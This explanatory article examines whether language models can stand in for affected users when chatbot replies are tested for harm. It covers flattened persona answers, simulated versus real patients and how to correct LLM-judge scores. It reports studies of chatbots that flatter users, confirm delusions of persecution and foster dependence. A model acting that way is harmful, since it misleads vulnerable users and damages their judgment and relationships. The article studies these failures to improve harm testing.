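Names sometimes worked better than labels. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", most models' answers moved closer to those of Black participants. People sign what they write with their names, so a name may lead the model towards text by members of the group instead of text about them. Unfortunately, a name doesn't indicate whether someone is in debt or has panic attacks.

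### The right average without the people at risk

In the same experiments, the models' answers for a group varied less than the answers of the group's real members, an effect called *flattening*. This happened on nearly every measure, for nearly every group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five answer categories in 100 attempts.

Suppose 100 borrowers who fit the same persona read the blunt loan refusal and rate how upset they are, and a model answers the same question 100 times as that persona.

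| How upset, 1 to 7 | Borrowers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model gets the average exactly right, so a tester who compared only averages would miss that 15 of the 100 borrowers are at 6 or 7 and none of the model's answers are. Collecting another thousand answers wouldn't change this. The tester could write a separate persona for those 15 if she knew they had all just received eviction notices, but that would require already knowing who was at risk.

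To get more varied answers, developers can make a model's output more random by raising a setting called *temperature*. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's until it wrote gibberish, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to a European survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each person, then compared the models' answers with the person's own. They also estimated the typical human answer for each profile.

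| Correlation with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | The real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer for the profile | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The real person's own answer | 0.28 | 0.26 | – |

The models were closer to the typical answer than the real people were. People's own answers correlated with the typical answers at only 0.44, which is also roughly the best anyone could do at predicting individuals from these profiles. The models' correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 are about 60% of that maximum. Much of the failure to predict individuals therefore comes from the profiles, which don't contain enough about each person, and only part of it comes from the models.

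The profile explained 19% of the variation in people's answers. It produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers, so differences between profiles were too large overall. Asking the model again added only 12% as much variation as there is among real people with the same profile, so differences within a profile nearly vanished. If this carries over to harm ratings, a model might exaggerate how much more desperate borrowers in debt are than comfortable ones, and make all those in debt sound equally desperate.

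The models also relied on few traits, usually one close in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the leading trait from the profile, the second-ranked trait took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. If the question is about a loan, a persona that mentions both debt and depression may therefore produce an answer almost entirely about debt.

Several other tests from 2026 found similar results. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had models judge how likely various conclusions were, with a different persona for each of 30 answers, and the models' answers still varied less than people's. Claude Opus 4.6, tested without personas, gave almost the same score all 30 times. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), models answered for groups of people rating how likeable websites were. Groups that disagreed strongly in real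 life were no further apart in the models' answers than groups that disagreed less. Adding detail to the personas barely improved the match with people's moral judgments.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) is more worrying for tests about money, because the models it studied rarely mentioned social class. Eight models wrote free text as people described by 26 attributes. On average, the text mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. A model can use a trait without mentioning it, so these figures don't prove that the models ignored class. But a tester can't assume that every line of a long persona affects the answer.

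### How much a persona can explain

Persona prompting can help only to the extent that the persona's traits are related to people's answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this relationship in ten sets of human ratings of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The raters' recorded traits explained at most 10.6% of the variation in any set. For comparison, voters' traits explained 72% of the variation in how they voted in the 2012 US presidential election.

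Telling models about the rater's traits made only a modest difference. When GPT-4 had the rater's persona, its agreement with individual raters on irony rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.20, but its predictions on two sets of toxicity ratings became slightly worse. In the emotion study, giving models the writers' demographics hardly changed the models' accuracy.

On survey questions, by contrast, the models predicted people's answers well when those answers were closely related to their traits, and less well as the relationship weakened. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a statistical formula fitted to the real answers could explain, without having seen any of those answers. So when persona prompting fails on ratings, the persona may include too little information relevant to the ratings.

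These figures could understate how much a persona can help a vulnerable user. Hu and Collier measured whether a trait raises or lowers a person's ratings in general. Aisha would judge most replies as anyone else would, so her anorexia would hardly affect her ratings overall, but it matters a great deal for advice about dieting. A formula that gives each trait a constant effect would miss most of this. The datasets also recorded mostly demographics and attitudes, with very little about illness or hardship.

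A persona's content matters more than its length. Fröhling and colleagues describe research in which a person's three most relevant past opinions helped a model as much as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined. In other work they review, irrelevant details such as a name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with correct answers. Both findings are reasons not to add details just to make a persona lifelike.

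### Models and disabled raters

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) tested how closely models' judgments of harm match those of the people affected. They collected 175 *ableist* comments (ones that express prejudice against disabled people) and 25 harmless ones. They then had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate the comments from 1 to 10, once for toxicity and once for ableism.

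| Average rating | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini | 5.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude | 6.5 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama | 6.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |

GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the toxicity of ableist comments significantly lower than disabled people did, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of non-disabled people. When the question named ableism, Gemini's ratings were still lower than disabled people's, but Claude's were higher. The same model can therefore be too lenient or too severe depending on one word in the question, and no single correction would fit all four models.

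The models also made very large errors on some kindly meant comments, which the averages don't show. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.7 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8. Another comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude rated it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people rated it 1.3 because it was objecting to the slur. For toxicity, the rank correlation between each model's scores and disabled people's was between 0.36 and 0.51, so the models put the comments in only roughly the same order as disabled people did.

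Disabled participants also found the models' explanations generic and judgmental. Smith, Chilton and Bragg got a more favourable result in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026). GPT-4o marked ableist phrases in seven short stories, explained the problem and suggested corrections. Disabled people did the same, and the researchers merged their comments into one set of notes per story. More than 100 other disabled people then read both sets. They agreed with each set about equally, 72% of the time on average. Overall, 44% preferred the model's notes and 23% preferred the disabled annotators'.

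This result deserves some weight because the judges were the people concerned. But readers liked the model's notes largely for their clarity and format, and they had been told that both sets came from an AI. GPT-4o had also written the stories and drafted the summaries of the disabled annotators' comments, which the researchers then edited. Agreeing with a note is also easier than writing one, and a reader can accept all of a model's notes without noticing what they missed. In six of the seven stories, readers rated the human notes slightly higher for finding the ableist phrases.

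Both studies took their ratings from models that are now old. Neither study tested whether the model would do better if told to answer as a disabled person. Smith and colleagues deliberately left that out because they wanted to know how the model judges without that instruction.

### Simulated patients and real people

Simulating a user is harder than simulating a rater, because the model must also decide what to reveal, misunderstand and ignore. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with real people in a medical setting. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and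 choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they received the full scenario themselves. People who used them did so in fewer than 35% of cases, worse than the group without a chatbot. The researchers then replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks, which covered airlines and shopping.

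| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Chatbot completed the customer's task | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have thought that users recognise a relevant condition almost twice as often as they do. The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios were difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients chose the right course of action 10 percentage points more often, real people did so only 2 or 3 points more often. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's. Flattening appeared here too. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

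Real people left out information the chatbot needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, it was missing from the first message, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds or more of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer.

The customers in the other study were also untidy, writing short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. People complained when the chatbot made a mistake, while simulators tended to try something else without complaining. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the chatbot. A simulated borrower would presumably mention at once that she has no savings, while a real one might only ask whether 29% is a normal interest rate.

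The simulators also rated the chatbot too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated it much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though its ratings for task completion were slightly lower. If simulated users rate hurtful replies as generously, their distress scores will be too low, but this study didn't test that because nobody in it was in distress.

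More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users, and four models trained specifically for the role did worse than the best general ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, which made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. That was a small trial with one model, so a better prompt may still work.

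The errors are larger for some groups than for others. For *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did similar shopping tasks. Simulated users were least accurate at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer moved the chatbot's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, so a small difference between two chatbots may reflect the choice of simulator more than the chatbots themselves.

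The human participants in these comparisons were also playing a role. The students playing patients did not have headaches, and the people playing customers had no flight to catch. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone who has just read about them, but they may also be too frightened to describe them clearly. The comparisons therefore show that models play the role differently from people, but not how closely either resembles someone who is actually ill.

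### Where simulation has worked

Simulation has worked for average comparisons in ordinary situations. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with a chatbot on mathematics problems or documents. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style produced ratings that correlated with people's ratings at 0.7 on both tasks. That is high enough to distinguish strong chatbots from weak ones, at a small fraction of the cost of recruiting people.

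Market researchers got even better results in a test described by Suchecki and Florès, which used 57 surveys about personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. Models described in words how likely they were to buy each product, and software matched the words to points on a scale. The resulting ranking of products was about 90% as reliable as repeating the survey with people. The spread of answers was also realistic, which suggests that flattening depends partly on asking the model for a number. A tester could easily try this with harm by having the model describe the borrower's reaction in words first, then converting the description to a score.

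Giving the model a real person's own words also seems to help. In research that Fröhling and colleagues review, models predicted people's survey answers best when they had read an interview with the person, and detailed survey data worked about as well. Models given only age, gender, race and politics did much worse. Similarly, in studies of human couples, asking the partner worked better than imagining being the partner. But across 19 experiments with detailed "digital twins" of real people, which Suchecki and Florès also summarise, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only about 0.2.

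The successes support using simulated users in harm testing to compare many chatbots or to find replies that upset the typical borrower. They give little support for using simulated users to estimate how many borrowers a reply would devastate, because that number depends on the unusual people whom models tend to leave out. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare chatbots broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The second step is far harder to do ethically with users in crisis.

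### Using stand-ins to list possible harms

Some testers want a list of things that could go wrong rather than a score. A model answering as a user can be wrong about most users and still suggest a harm that everyone else had missed, so variety matters more than accuracy for this purpose. Demographic labels aren't the best way to get that variety. When Wang and colleagues asked models questions such as what harms an imaginary app could cause, random personas full of details like a cat named George generally produced a wider range of answers than age, race or gender did.

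In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) used human and model stand-ins to identify the harms of biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring. Short scenarios described the AI's fault from the position of a patient, a job applicant, a developer or an institution, and each respondent chose up to two harms from a list. The human respondents were 251 students, mostly aged 18 to 25 and mostly studying science or technology, who had attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions.

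The results are mainly students' guesses about patients, with a model's guess mixed in, though they look like the patients' own views. For example, when a diagnostic system relied on a poor proxy, 79% of answers named stereotyping as a harm to the patient group. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are mainly guesses, and note that some respondents chose violence in scenarios that contained none. They did not analyse the model's answers separately, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT-4 imagined patients any better or worse than the students did. Its list of harms is a useful place to start, but the percentages aren't a good basis for deciding which harms a developer deals with first.

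## Is the affected person's own judgment the right standard?

A patient can report how a faulty diagnosis affected her, whereas students and language models can only guess. Researchers who test raters' accuracy therefore often treat the affected person's answer as correct and any difference from it as the rater's error. The argument for this is that harm is at least partly a matter of experience, and only the affected person has that experience, so other judges should match her judgment. The strength of this argument depends on which kind of harm is being scored.

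### What only the user can know

If the borrower says the blunt loan refusal humiliated her, a rater can't correct her by pointing out that the advice was sound. Nobody else has better access to what she felt, though her report may still be inaccurate. She may be too polite to complain, remember the conversation badly, or mean something different by "5 out of 7" than another person does.

She also knows things about her next step that no rater does, such as whether she has already filled in half of the lender's form. People still mispredict their own behaviour, like the students who imagined accepting $5 to dance. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, participants who intended to follow the chatbot's advice were more likely to report, two to three weeks later, that they had. But participants who had found the advice surprising were also more likely to follow it, even after accounting for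 their intentions. Intentions are useful evidence, but a record of what she did would be better.

Whether a chatbot's advice leaves a user worse off depends on what would have happened without it, which she can't observe. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies. So a user who says that a chatbot's advice helped may feel better for some other reason.

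Harm can also go unnoticed. If James leaves his inheritance in a savings account while his credit-card debt grows, he loses money whether or not he ever calculates the loss. Harm isn't entirely a matter of experience, so the argument for the user's authority doesn't cover his case.

The borrower's authority over outcomes extends only to how much they matter to her. She might rather pay a great deal of interest than move her children to another school. A debt adviser can calculate the interest better than she can, but can't work out how much the school matters to her. Even here, she may misjudge how she would feel about outcomes she has never lived through, just as healthy people misjudge how they would feel on dialysis.

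### Whether the numbers mean the same thing

Comparing a user's rating with a rater's is valid only if both use the scale in the same way. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives an example of how experience can change a person's use of a scale. A person with chronic pain rates it at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same chronic pain at 5. The chronic pain is no milder, but the person now thinks of a 10 as something more severe. Researchers call this *scale recalibration*. It differs from adaptation, in which the person actually feels better.

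If patients change the standards by which they judge their lives, their surprisingly high ratings could be partly an illusion, and healthy people's low guesses about life with illness would be less wrong than they look. Some patients do seem to change their standards. *Response shifting*, a review of interview studies, describes patients who came to judge their tiredness against that of sicker patients or against their own worst days. In 2005, *Misimagining the Unimaginable* concluded that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people also mispredict how illness would affect them emotionally.

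Three years later, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested how much of the gap was due to recalibration. They recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 23 situations, from having dandruff to being paralysed from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They then rated short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes, saw all 25 of their ratings in order and could change them.

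The ranking makes the test informative because someone who has only become a more generous rater should rate everything higher, which leaves the order unchanged.

| | If patients only use the scale differently | If patients see their own illness differently | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of all 25 conditions | Higher than other people's | About the same | About the same |
| Rank of their own illness | The same | Better | Better |
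| Rating of the other group's illness | Higher | The same | The same |

The results fit a real difference in how patients see their own illness. Illness still mattered, since people with neither disease rated their own quality of life at 83, compared with 73 for lung patients and 79 for diabetes patients. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a later article on severely brain-injured patients, also concludes that recalibration can't mainly explain the gap.

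Patients might apply a more lenient standard to themselves than to a list of conditions, and the ranking wouldn't reveal it. Lung patients rated the description of lung disease only slightly higher than people without it did, but the gap was much larger when patients rated their own lives. Those whose illness resembled the description rated their own quality of life at 72, while people with neither disease rated the description at 54. The patients might equally have been counting good things in their lives that the description left out.

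Lacey and colleagues also compared different people at one time, so their test can't show whether one person's standards change over time. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises this problem for newly disabled patients who expected to feel better and later reported little change. If their standards rose in the meantime, some may have improved without their ratings showing it.

For harm testing, this evidence supports taking affected people's ratings seriously, even when they differ from everyone else's. It also suggests asking people both to rate a reply with a number and to place it among concrete events, for example between a curt email from the bank and a call from a debt collector.

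### Patients or the public

Health economists have argued for decades about whose judgment of an illness should count. Public bodies often compare treatments by the *quality-adjusted life years* they produce. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness counts as a fraction of that. *Imagining Life with a Genetic Disorder* (Paul, 2021) reports that official bodies in Britain, Canada and the United States, as well as the World Health Organization, all preferred at the time to get this fraction by asking the general public.

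The best argument for asking patients is that the public doesn't know what it is rating. One influential study used descriptions of under 35 words because people couldn't absorb more. Even Paul, who had studied phenylketonuria, a genetic disease that requires a very low-protein diet from birth, for at least 15 years, assumed that patients missed burgers and ice cream. When she interviewed them, she learned that many had never acquired a taste for such food. A bigger problem was being left out, because most social occasions involve eating.

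Defenders of public values can reply that the money is the public's and that anyone may need treatment one day. They can also point to how patients adapt. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, discusses a paper by Menzel and colleagues that separates better from worse reasons for patients' high ratings. Learning new skills or starting new activities makes life better. Denial, lowered expectations and forgetting what full health was like are more doubtful grounds for saying that an illness does little harm. Philosophers make a similar point about a contented slave, whose contentment doesn't show that slavery is harmless.

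Using patients' ratings can also disadvantage patients. As with dialysis, a higher rating for life with an illness makes death seem worse but the illness less bad. A health service that relied on these ratings would therefore be more willing to pay to keep patients alive but less willing to pay to cure them.

Menzel and colleagues think patients' values describe life with an illness more accurately than the public's, and note that people who have adapted to an illness wouldn't necessarily choose it over full health. As a compromise, they suggest having the public do the rating after learning what living with the illness is like and how patients adapt. Brazier considers this promising but hard to do well.

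The two sides are partly answering different questions. Patients are better placed to say what an illness is like, but a health service must also decide how to share money among people with different illnesses. A tester scoring harm to the borrower needs to know what the reply is like for her. A developer faces a problem more like the health service's when deciding whether to make every answer about loans more cautious, which would help some users and annoy many others.

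### When users approve of what may harm them

Chatbot developers already collect huge numbers of first-party judgments through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that users' approval can be a poor guide to harm.

In a live experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to make amends. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective. The flattery was often hard to spot. For example, one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional"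 but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Being less willing to apologise is harmful only if the user was at fault, and nobody could check that in participants' own conflicts. The other person might also have suffered, and the user's approval doesn't measure that.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use no chatbot or to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less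 time with others.

That difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory. But both findings came from users themselves, who praised the chatbot when asked about it and reported a slightly less satisfying social life when asked about that. A tester who wants to know about harm can therefore still ask users, but needs to ask about their lives as well as the product.

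*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, used a model to search more than 500,000 real conversations that Claude users had rated. The model looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgments or lead her to act against her own values. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but it was well below average where users had acted against their values or given up their own judgment.

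The simplest explanation is that people rate a chatbot lower for harm they have noticed, and a person who has adopted a false belief hasn't noticed the harm. But the contrast partly results from how the model identified the second kind of harm, which was often by the user's expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

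People can still benefit from a chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which Flourish, a well-being app, helped students maintain positive moods but didn't reduce negative ones. Users may approve of a chatbot whether it helps them, harms them or does neither, so a tester needs evidence other than their approval to know which is happening.

### Five hard cases

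Besides the user's judgment at the time, a tester could use the user's later judgment, an expert's assessment or the observed outcome as the standard, but each fails in some cases.

| Case | User at the time | User later | Expert | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply confirms a delusion | Approves | May condemn it, if he recovers | Likely to see the danger | Depends partly on luck |
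| A user depends on a chatbot | Rates it highly | May regret the time spent | Needs to see weeks of use | Shows in sleep, work and friendships |
| A child | Knows if it was frightening | Understands more, remembers less | Knows the usual risks at that age | May take years to appear |
| A user changes her mind | Knows how it felt | Knows more of what followed | Can judge the advice on what was known then | Doesn't show what would have happened otherwise |
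| Affected people disagree | Gives several honest answers | May still disagree | Can look for the reasons | Differs between people |

Suppose a man falsely believes that his neighbours are poisoning his water, and a chatbot agrees. He is right that he feels relieved, but his view that the reply was good rests on that false belief. Sharma and colleagues found replies that endorsed persecution stories with words such as "CONFIRMED". For harm of this kind, a clinician's judgment should count for more than the user's. Relying on users' later judgment instead would leave out those who never recover. The user's reactions still matter for how the chatbot words its reply, since a flat contradiction might end the conversation before he accepts help. The clinician also needs the facts, because some people who think they are being followed are right.

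A dependent user's high rating is harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues tracked whether participants liked their chatbot more or less over four weeks. They also tracked whether participants became sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers treated as a sign of wanting the chatbot.

| | Wanted it more | Didn't want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

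The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less show a possible early sign of dependence, though this is not a diagnosis. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fell into this group. An early rating would also have been misleading, because participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

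An expert could make the opposite mistake and treat all heavy use as harmful. Sharma and colleagues studied summaries of conversations that showed strong reliance, and in about a quarter of them the user had no working support from other people. For someone that isolated, the right comparison may be between using the chatbot and talking to nobody. Her sleep, work and contact with others over several months would be better evidence than her rating of the chatbot or an expert's reaction to one transcript.

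A tester can rely on a child's own judgment for some questions but not others. A nine-year-old can say that a reply was scary or made her feel stupid, and adults shouldn't overrule her, but she can't judge what a dangerous diet might do to her in five years. Health researchers often ask parents to answer for children, but even relatives who know an adult patient well answer wrongly for them about a third of the time. Paul's mistake about burgers suggests that adults may notice what they themselves would miss having and overlook what bothers the child, such as being unable to eat the birthday cake. A teenager can judge more of the consequences herself, so a fixed rule for everyone under 18 would be too crude.

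People who change their minds may be right both times. The borrower could be hurt by the refusal tonight and grateful for it in a month. Some Claude users approved and sent AI-drafted messages, then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The later judgment usually takes in more of the consequences, but it is a worse record of how the person felt at the time. A week later, for example, the excluded ball-game players remembered their mood as better than it had been. Paul notes that people who have had a colostomy reversed sometimes rate life with one lower than current patients do. The former patients may be misremembering, or the current ones may be making the best of it.

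The reply itself can also cause the user's later approval. If a chatbot persuades a user to cut off her family, she may still endorse the decision a year later because she no longer talks to anyone who would have argued with her. In such cases, an expert should judge the advice by what the chatbot could have known when it gave it, since good advice sometimes ends badly.

When affected people disagree, there is no single first-party judgment to use as the standard. An expert might find that the few borrowers a reply devastates are in a different situation from the rest, in which case the tester has two groups to consider separately. If their situations are the same but they care about different things, more expertise won't settle the disagreement. Someone has to decide how many devastated users are too many, and should say openly that this is a decision.

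### Which judgment for which question

A tester who wants to learn how a reply feels should ask the affected users soon after they read it. This applies even to users who are deluded or very young, as long as they can express what they feel.

Records of what similar users did are the best standard for what users do next. Where no records exist, stated intentions are a reasonable substitute if the tester allows for people not always acting on them.

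To find out whether a reply leaves users worse off, researchers should compare their outcomes with those of similar people who got a different reply or none. Where such a comparison would be unethical or take too long, experts should estimate the likely consequences, and affected people should say how much each would matter to them. The user's own later judgment is a useful check on both methods, especially for harms such as regret that don't show up in financial or medical records.

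These answers will sometimes conflict, and averaging them would hide the conflict. Suppose the borrower rates her distress at the refusal as 6 out of 7, and an adviser rates the financial harm as 1. The average of 3.5 would make the response look moderately harmful, even though the separate scores suggest keeping the advice and changing the tone.

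## Checking and correcting scores against affected people

Once a tester has chosen a standard, she can measure how far a judge's scores are from it and correct for the difference. This process, called *calibration*, has seven steps. She sets the target, defines the population, recruits people from it, has them judge a random sample of the responses, compares their verdicts with the judge's, corrects the judge's overall figure, and reports the uncertainty for each subgroup. The arithmetic in the later steps is simple, but it can't correct mistakes made in the earlier ones.

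### Before anyone rates a reply

Affected people's ratings can be used to check or correct a judge's scores only if both answer the same question. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared patients' impressions of their chatbot conversations with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and concluded that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. If a tester used those satisfaction ratings to correct a judge's medical safety scores, the corrected scores would measure satisfaction instead of safety.

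The tester also needs a rule for turning several people's answers into one verdict. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic adults independently labelled 100 randomly chosen Reddit sentences for prejudice against autistic people, and they disagreed on 52. Counting a sentence as harmful if either of them objects, instead of only if both do, would raise the harm rate by 52 percentage points. Because the rule can change the result this much, the tester should choose it before she sees the ratings.

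Evaluators need to define a population of responses, such as every reply a chatbot gave in October to questions about borrowing, and a population of people, such as adults who owe more than they can repay. The definition of the second population should include people who will be hard to reach, because otherwise nobody will notice that they are missing from the sample.

The tester then draws the sample of responses at random. Some responses can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as she knows each one's chance and weights for it. A response with a one in ten chance counts as ten responses. But every response needs some chance of selection, including those the judge passed. If affected users check only the responses the judge flagged, they can find its false alarms but none of the harms it missed.

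### Correcting a yes-or-no score

Suppose a model judge reads 10,000 replies to people in debt and flags 8% as harmful. It flags half of the replies that people in debt consider harmful (a sensitivity of 0.50) and 2% of those they consider harmless (a specificity of 0.98).

If θ is the share of replies that affected users would call harmful, the judge's flags consist of the harmful replies it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

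flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

flag rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 12.5%

As a check, if 1,250 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the judge catches 625 of them and wrongly flags 175 (2%) of the other 8,750. That makes 800 flags, or 8% of all replies.

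The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. This judge understates harm when more than about 3.8% of replies are harmful. When fewer are, it overstates harm because false alarms outnumber missed harms.

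The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample as in the full set of replies. The two must also add up to more than 1, since otherwise the judge does no better than guessing. Each reply must have one settled verdict, so the tester needs a rule for disagreements.

In practice she has to estimate the two error rates, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose people in debt rate a separate random sample of 800 replies and call 100 harmful. The judge flagged 50 of those 100 and 14 of the other 700, which gives the sensitivity and specificity above. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected rate as

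[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flag rate among n replies, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful replies, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless ones. With these numbers, the 95% interval runs from about 9.1% to 15.9%. It is this wide largely because the denominator is the square of 0.48, and dividing by that multiplies the variance by more than four. A less accurate judge would multiply it by much more.

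The correction fixes the rate but not the individual verdicts. The tester now knows that about 625 of the 9,200 replies the judge passed are harmful, but she doesn't know which ones.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the judge instead scores 2,000 replies for safety from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.0. Affected users score a separate random sample of 200 replies from the same population, and their scores average 0.8 lower than the judge's scores for those 200 replies.

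The users' average for all replies equals the judge's average minus the average difference between the two:

average user score = average judge score − average of (judge score − user score)

This is true however bad the judge is. The tester can measure the first term cheaply on thousands of replies and estimate the second from the 200 that users rated:

corrected average = 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older technique from survey research.

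The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add up. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the differences one of 1.5, the 95% interval is

4.2 ± 1.96 × √(1.2²/2,000 + 1.5²/200) = 4.2 ± 0.21

or about 4.0 to 4.4. The 200 user-rated replies contribute 94% of the variance. Having the judge score another 20,000 replies would therefore hardly narrow the interval, while more user ratings would.

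Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that both sets of replies are random samples from the same source and that the judge was fixed in advance. A tester who adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 200 ratings can't then use those ratings to correct it. The ratings must also be independent. If ten people rate 20 replies each, one unusually severe rater affects 20 ratings, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The interval also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is less accurate with few ratings. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, points to resampling as an alternative for small samples.

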